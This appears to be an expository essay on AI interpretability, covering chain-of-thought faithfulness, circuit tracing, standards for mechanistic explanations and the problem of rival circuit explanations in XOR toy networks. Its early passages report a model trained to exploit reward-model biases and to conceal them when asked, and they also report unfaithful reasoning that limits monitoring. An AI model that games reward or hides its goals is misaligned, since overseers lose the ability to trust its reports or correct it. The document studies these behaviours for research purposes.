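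Planted hints are artificial, and models' explanations might mention ordinary influences more reliably, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies without planting anything. Suppose someone asks a model whether one river is longer than another, then asks again with the rivers swapped. If the model answers yes both times and gives plausible but different reasoning each time, the reasoning can't have determined both answers. The paper found such behaviour on standard test questions. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

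These tests are better at finding unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning. A chain of thought that mentions a hint may still leave out causes of the answer that nobody planted. *Lie to Me* also reports a distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is how well an observer can keep track of a model by reading its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors.

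Developers can also train a model to leave things out. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, so it did not disclose them when asked. Features connected with the biases were nevertheless active in its conversations. One was active on all 100 short messages in a chat format, but on only one of the same messages without that format. The model tended to add an unrequested verse to its poems, and suppressing these features cut the probability of the verse from about 48% to about 12%.

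Zerilli thought supervised networks were too simple to have deceptive motives, but this model had acquired a goal that its own account left out. Asking the model could not reveal the goal, but the reconstruction did. However, the researchers already knew which goal to look for, and finding an unknown one would be much harder.

### Standards for explanations of mechanisms

Circuit tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what networks do by finding the parts and steps responsible. Earlier surrogate models mostly described behaviour, and their makers could judge them by comparing their outputs with those of the original model. An explanation of a mechanism has to meet further standards, and philosophers have begun to suggest what they are.

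In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for a valid explanation in this field. It must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. The model's explanation that it carries the 1 makes testable predictions and describes a chain of steps, but it seems to fail the condition about real entities, since the researchers found nothing in the network that carries the 1. The same objection could also be made to the reconstruction, because its features belong to the copy, though the interventions connect those features to the original.

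Several valid explanations may compete, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi choose between them by their virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three virtues most important:

- **Simplicity**, which they can measure by the number of entities, by the length of the description or by the shortest program that would produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently.
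- **Fruitfulness**, meaning success with new data that the explanation wasn't built to fit.
- **Being hard to vary.** An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit would increase log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. If people can keep patching an explanation to fit each awkward result, it lacks this virtue.

Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for connecting separate observations. Its measure is

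log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ].

For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 + 9" feature is also active in journal citations, where the model has to predict a year. If a journal has published one volume a year since 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. If a researcher's attempt to disable a feature has a 50% chance of succeeding, sums and citations both go wrong with probability ½ if they share the feature, compared with ¼ if they use separate features that fail independently. When both go wrong, the shared-feature explanation therefore scores log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, and the separate-features explanation scores zero. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

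Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and testable predictions. They rate them poorly for co-explanation and appeal to general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. The citation example shows that this is a fault of common practice, not of the approach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think more highly of compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. Someone could prove how well a model adds two-digit numbers by running all 10,000 sums, but that proof would be long and explain nothing. A good explanation allows a shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to produce useful proofs of this kind for much larger models.

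Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers in the field often assume a network has one true set of parts. Researchers who hold this assumption are troubled by feature splitting, in which a larger set of features divides one concept into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues encountered feature splitting when they wrote twelve texts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. They argue that interpretability researchers should choose the parts that best help them predict and control a model for the purpose at hand.

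They also separate two meanings of "feature". It can mean a component inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, or what the component stands for, which they call its content. Researchers can find the vehicle and still get the content wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5, and corrected the label only after plotting its activity on every two-digit sum. Labels are probably wrong more often for vaguer concepts than for arithmetic, where researchers can check every case.

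Williams and colleagues want researchers to also use a model's behaviour as evidence about its mechanism. Mistakes in adding numbers would be a good place to look. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is 10 too low, and only when there is something to carry. A model that misjudged the rough size of the answer could give one that is 10 too high or too low on any sum.

### Several reconstructions of one network

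If two incompatible reconstructions fit a network equally well, passing the tests doesn't show that either is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two research teams published explanations of the same model that looked valid but contradicted each other.

A tiny network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Computer scientists call this function XOR. The network has two units:

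P = a + b

Q = max(0, 2 × (a + b) − 1)

output = 3P − 2Q.

| Inputs equal to 1 | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two different accounts fit every row. In one, P detects "at least one" by counting any value above 0 as a yes, Q detects "both" by counting only 3 as a yes, and the output is "P and not Q". In the other, Q detects "at least one", P detects "both", and the output is "Q and not P".

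An intervention can distinguish between the accounts. With both inputs at 0, a researcher sets Q to 1. The output should become 1 if Q detects "at least one", but stay at 0 if Q detects "both", because a value of 1 would then still count as a no. The network gives −2, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so the result fits the account in which Q detects "both".

Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations down to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three units to compute XOR, and then searched it for explanations. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that made no mistakes. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps such as "and" and "or", for a total of more than 45,000. They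 then started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to test where in the network each might be. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones.

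These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues say, and language models could be different. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This gives some reason to think that cases like 36 + 59 have fewer alternatives, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction of such a case is unique.

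One reply is that it is normal for a network to have many explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation always assumes some level of detail, so one network will have different interpretations at different levels. If people could choose the level freely each time, any comparison of how two networks work would become only a comparison of their outputs. This agrees with the pluralism of Williams and colleagues, but it doesn't account for the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed and the explanations they counted still conflicted.

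*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only the smallest faithful ones, which challenges Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that simplicity might decide between competing explanations. In one of its examples, swapping parts of the network turns one minimal explanation into another, so any measure of simplicity that treats those parts alike must rate the two explanations equally. Realists think that a network runs one particular algorithm whether or not anyone can find it. The paper responds that they may be right, but they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

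Pragmatists don't need to choose a single explanation, since they ask only whether an explanation helps people predict or control the network. This works if the rival circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs but kept the task the same, in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found circuits with different parts that did the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in what they did. The two results are compatible, because the papers varied different things. It is not yet known whether circuits made of features, like those in the addition graph, have as many rivals as circuits made from a network's original components.

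In the addition case, rival reconstructions matter more for some claims than for others. The claim that the last digit of 36 affects the last digit of the answer would hold in any reconstruction, and anyone can check it by changing the 6. The claim that the model estimates the answer's size separately depends on which features the researchers extracted, although the interventions support it. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers what happens when a company files a claim of the second kind with a regulator, when an equally defensible analysis might have reversed it. The company could reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with different reasonable choices and filing only the claims that hold up every time.
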